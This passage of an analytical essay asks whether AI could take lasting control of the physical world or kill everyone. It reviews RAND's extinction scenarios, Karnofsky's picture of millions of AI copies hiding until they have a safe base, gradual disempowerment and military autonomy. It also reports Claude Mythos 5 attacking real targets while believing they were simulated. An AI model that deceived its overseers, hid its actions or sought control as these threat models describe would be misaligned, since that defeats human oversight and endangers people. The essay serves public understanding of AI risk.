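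Permits could cause longer delays, especially if local people objected to the factories. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the expansion but doubts it would stop it. He argues that if one American state refused the factories, they could be built in another, and that a country that refused them would fall behind one that didn't. His argument depends on governments competing, but they might cooperate if they came to see robot factories as a shared danger.

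The largest uncertainty comes before any of these delays, because Binder's calculation starts with AI that can do any remote job at a competitive cost. In August 2026 he wrote that current systems were not close to this. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, fairly commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The calculation shows how fast machines could multiply once they no longer needed people, while Brooks and Lee mostly doubt that machines will reach that point soon.

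### How much warning would people have?

The time left before machines could replace human labour depends on how much of the work they already do:

time left = doubling time × log₂(work needed / work already automated)

If robots do 1% of the necessary work and their number doubles every year, they will do all of it in about 6.6 years. Starting from 10%, it will take 3.3 years, and from 50%, one year. A government that waited until robots did 10% of the work would therefore have little more than three years to agree on a policy, pass laws and enforce them, or less than two months if the number of robots doubled every 16 days.

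The first doublings would probably be slower than the formula suggests, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and too little metal for such rapid growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take four or five years to double after full automation became possible, then about two more years to double again. The number of robots would grow faster, from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years.

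That is much more time than people have in the Bankless scenario, and the build-out would be hard to miss. But its early years might not look dangerous. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, and factories might hire more people than before. Voters would see rising prices, new jobs and a boom in investment, and many would want the boom to continue. People would also have less warning if companies had already built millions of robots before AI could run them without human help.

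Countries might worry more about each other than about AI. As Binder points out, a country that started two years earlier would have four times the industrial output of its rival if both doubled every year. It could turn some of that output into weapons. Its rival would then have a strong reason to speed up just when both might benefit from slowing down.

Jobs that are hard to automate would delay AI's independence from human workers more than they would delay economic growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. An economy could therefore be 95% automated and growing very fast while its machines still needed human electricians. Lee's argument would hold until robots could do all the essential repairs.

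One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots that can do the physical jobs only people can do now, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. The reader admitted that this would be very expensive and that countries would have to enforce it worldwide. A ban covering only robots that can repair power grids and chip factories would cost less and still keep computers dependent on people. But it would be hard to enforce, because a robot that can repair a washing machine may need only new software to repair a transformer.

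## Could an AI kill everyone or take lasting control with the means that exist?

In 2025 three researchers at RAND tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They began as sceptics, which makes their work an unusually direct test of the extinction claim by technical specialists. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and Vermeer summarised it for the public in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

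They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as success. They considered how an AI might use nuclear war, disease and climate change, which many people already see as existential dangers.

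### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

In the nuclear scenario, the AI can somehow launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably still survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

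If each of 12,000 nuclear warheads flattened 100 square kilometres, which is more than most modern ones would, the blasts would cover 1.2 million square kilometres, or less than 1% of the Earth's land. But more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, which also cover only a small share of the land. Such an attack could therefore kill billions of people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild.

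The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off when they heard about the pandemic, because the AI would still have to reach them.

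That judgement assumes the laboratory work would succeed, and the failures of well-staffed weapons programmes are a reason to doubt that. Even if it went perfectly, the problem of isolated communities would remain.

In the climate scenario, industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave people nowhere to live. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the full report says this scenario could falsify the hypothesis but leaves AI's role unclear.

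This plan needs no new science, but it would be very hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. The plan would release 300 million tonnes over 30 years, or 10 million tonnes a year, which is more than 700 times the increase they had detected. Scientists would very probably notice, so the AI would need some way to stop governments from acting on the findings.

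Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident in any of these ways, but that it is still "not absurd" to think AI could do it. This contradicts the strongest version of the engineering objection, that such a catastrophe is impossible, but supports the weaker claim that most plans for extinction would be slow, costly or easy to detect.

### What would the AI need?

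Vermeer's team decided that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to get people's help and hide its actions until it succeeded
- the ability to keep going without people.

Whether an AI aims to kill everyone or take control depends on how developers train it and what people ask it to do, and has little to do with physical difficulty. An AI also doesn't always need to build anything to control physical systems. Warheads and chemical plants already exist, and are protected by locks, codes, guards and procedures. Knowing how hard it is to make a warhead may not help someone judge whether an AI could deceive the people who can launch one.

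A plan gets harder to hide as the physical work grows. If each helper has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, a plan with 50 helpers has about a 60% chance of staying secret for one year but only an 8% chance for five. Physical bottlenecks therefore protect people partly by giving them more time to discover the plan.

The helpers might not know what they were helping with, though. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most didn't know they were working on an atomic bomb. But a government ran that project under wartime secrecy, and Soviet spies still found out about it.

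Engineers' experience matters most in judging whether an AI could continue without people. In Vermeer's scenarios, society would start to collapse while many people were still alive, and the AI would have to find the survivors. It would need electricity, working computers and some way to reach remote places after most of the people who maintained these systems had died. Present robots can't do those people's work.

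Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had everything on the list, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three measures would make extinction physically harder, whether or not an AI caused it.

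### Is extinction the right test?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such dangers, replied that Vermeer's team had tested the wrong thing. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. An AI that gained lasting control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

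This is the best reply to the argument from physical difficulty, because an AI in secure control would have no deadline and could wait decades for robots and factories. Even a small yearly risk would add up. If an AI indifferent to people had a 0.5% chance of ending humanity in any given year, people would have about an 8% chance of surviving 500 years.

The AI could also keep people working in power stations and chip factories until machines could replace them. Its dependence on human workers, which Timothy B. Lee gave as a reason not to fear rule by machines, would then protect people's lives for a while but not necessarily their freedom.

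But Rotterdam is a poor model for how an AI would gain that control. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops were in the country and could threaten other cities. Germany then governed the Netherlands with soldiers, police and the cooperation of Dutch officials. The occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. An AI would likewise need a believable threat and some way to enforce its orders. To stay in control permanently, it would also have to prevent anyone from rescuing the people it ruled.

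The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. That is true, but nobody can assess methods that haven't been described. Vermeer's team chose to study complete extinction, and their findings are evidence against the claim that an AI could easily cause it, but don't show that people would keep control. Public debate often uses "doom" to mean either extinction or loss of control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes.

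### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people. (The podcast Clearer Thinking lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who works on its safety policy.) His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Take an AI that needs 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to work at human speed. The computing used for training could then pay for

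10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years of work

That is enough to run 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, which he says is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more cheaply, so their numbers could grow quickly. Karnofsky suggests imagining a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to take over the Earth using only the internet.

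The result depends heavily on how much computing is needed for training. If training a human-level AI took a thousandth as much computing, the same calculation would give 320,000 copies, about as many as the employees of a very large company. The developer might own many more computers than it had used for training, or the copies might buy more, but the copies would start with a much smaller advantage.

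People could also switch off the computers, which Karnofsky agrees would make a takeover harder. He thinks the copies would mostly behave well until they had a safe place to operate, perhaps on property rented by human allies or hidden inside a company's own data centre. From there they could develop weapons or break into other people's military equipment. He points out that most civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, but people can start fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win.

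Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies would cooperate against humanity, because he wants to know whether they could win if they tried. Real AI systems might have different goals, and some might expose the others. If they all cooperated, having several companies with rival AIs would not protect anyone.

An engineer could still object that 320 million remote workers could quickly design a drone factory but would need someone else to build it. Karnofsky answers that people would probably do this work anyway, because AI would be profitable. Companies would spread it through the economy and might let it operate vehicles, robots and weapons, in which case the AI would get its access to the physical world mainly from its owners.

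### Giving control away

People can lose control without an AI planning a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen through many separate decisions to use AI because it is cheaper or better. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind a rival that relies on AI.

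Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did nearly all the work, workers would receive much less money, and a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments that rely on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

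Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. A government with automated security forces might not face that risk. It could also use AI to predict protests and stop them early.

People might live comfortably for a long time while their influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could follow, even if no person or AI intended it, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if the economy stopped maintaining what people need to survive. Vermeer's team thought extinction would require an AI that aimed at it, because they were considering a deliberate attack with existing means.

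The argument is more convincing about disempowerment than about extinction. A business may outbid a farmer for land, but this doesn't explain why every community would lose the means to feed itself, especially if people still owned property and had some political power when the process began. Extinction would require them to lose nearly all of that property and power as well.

Physical bottlenecks would slow this process, since someone has to build the machines before they can replace soldiers, drivers or electricians. But the delay only gives people time to decide whether they want the machines, and they may well want them.

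Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such accounts for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People still decide whether to use what a new technology may make possible. Jedlička argues that the accounts include changes that reinforce the danger but leave out those that would hold it back, such as protest, political conflict and changes in public opinion.

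This is a strong objection to the idea that disempowerment will happen if current trends continue. Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance and replied that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that states could use AI to make resistance harder. But they gave no strong reason to think the companies or states would always win.

The history of nuclear technology supports both sides. Public opposition greatly slowed nuclear power in many countries, but countries that felt threatened by their rivals still built nuclear weapons. People may find it easier to refuse an AI-run factory in their town than an AI-run air force that their government says it needs.

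### Who decides what AI may control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control even if AI becomes much more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI might be able to run a power station well, but it has no power over the station until somebody connects it to the controls and lets it act.

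They expect organisations to give AI this sort of access slowly. A hospital or an airline can suffer badly from one mistake, so it has reason to test a system thoroughly first. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because letting them learn from crashes was too dangerous.

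Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to an AI that pursues a goal too literally. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They also want organisations to monitor each system, limit its access, and design it to stop safely when something goes wrong. These are ordinary engineering practices that don't depend on the AI having good intentions.

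Narayanan and Kapoor think audits, automatic limits and regulation can preserve control without a person approving every action. They accept that requiring such approval would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person would either approve everything without checking it or lose out to a less safe competitor. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor add that badly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be good for business.

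Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when mistakes quickly cause visible harm and hurt whoever made them. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence after safety problems and fell behind its rival Waymo. They admit that social media has gone less well, because it is hard to prove which harms the companies' algorithms have caused. Gradual disempowerment would probably be more like social media, since no single decision to use AI would cause an obvious accident.

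Testing also works only if an AI behaves the same way when the stakes rise. Claude Mythos 5 often attacked real targets while reasoning that they were simulated, so its behavior depended partly on what it believed about its situation. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and use. They may be right, but engineering problems can remain unsolved for years, as the makers of self-driving cars found.

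Some readers wonder how much control people would keep. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets an interview with Narayanan as predicting that AI will take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, though it acknowledges that it may have misunderstood the theory. The executive might then still be able to overrule the AI but seldom know enough independently of it to do so.

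### How much control have people handed over?

By late 2026, people had given AI much more freedom with software than with heavy machinery. Claude had rewritten Bun under one engineer's direction, but the plants in PLCBench were simulated, and most humanoid robots were still in laboratories and showrooms. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that dangerous physical systems will come late.

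In 2016 Google began using an AI system to recommend settings for cooling its data centres, and staff carried out the recommendations. The staff found this took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the system change the settings itself. Google kept safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. This shows that human approval can easily disappear from a routine task, but also that an organisation can remove it and still keep other protections.

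Organisations don't always keep those protections. Even the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in AI safety, left internet access on during its hacking tests and had no system designed to monitor them live. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions decide what AI is allowed to access, but the institute made that decision carelessly.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This is a large gap, because armed forces own the most dangerous machines and face rivals who may be automating theirs. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the US president had directed the military and security agencies to speed up their use of AI.

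Also in June 2026, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that encourages the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI while putting limits on them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems that people can supervise, stop and control manually, and would create a record of failures and near misses. But the Pentagon office that would check the systems' testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

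The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. This would make Vermeer's nuclear scenario less likely, because a person would still have to decide, but it wouldn't stop an AI from deceiving that person. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that RAND's full report treats false information aimed at people with launch authority as a serious risk.

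In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to start operating, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The army, navy and other services will each set up their own command under it, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

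These plans show that the Pentagon wants many more uncrewed machines, but not how much the machines will decide for themselves. A remotely piloted drone, for example, has no crew, but a person makes every decision. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement and the secrecy of classified programmes make it hard to measure how much control armed forces have given to AI.

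It also matters whether people can take back control. When hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it by hand because the substations still had manual switches and the crews knew how to use them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills once AI seems likely to replace them, even before it does. Much of that skill is tacit, so it would be hard to recover once lost. If an AI ran a power grid for 20 years, most of the experienced operators would have retired, and people might be unable to switch off the AI without losing the electricity.
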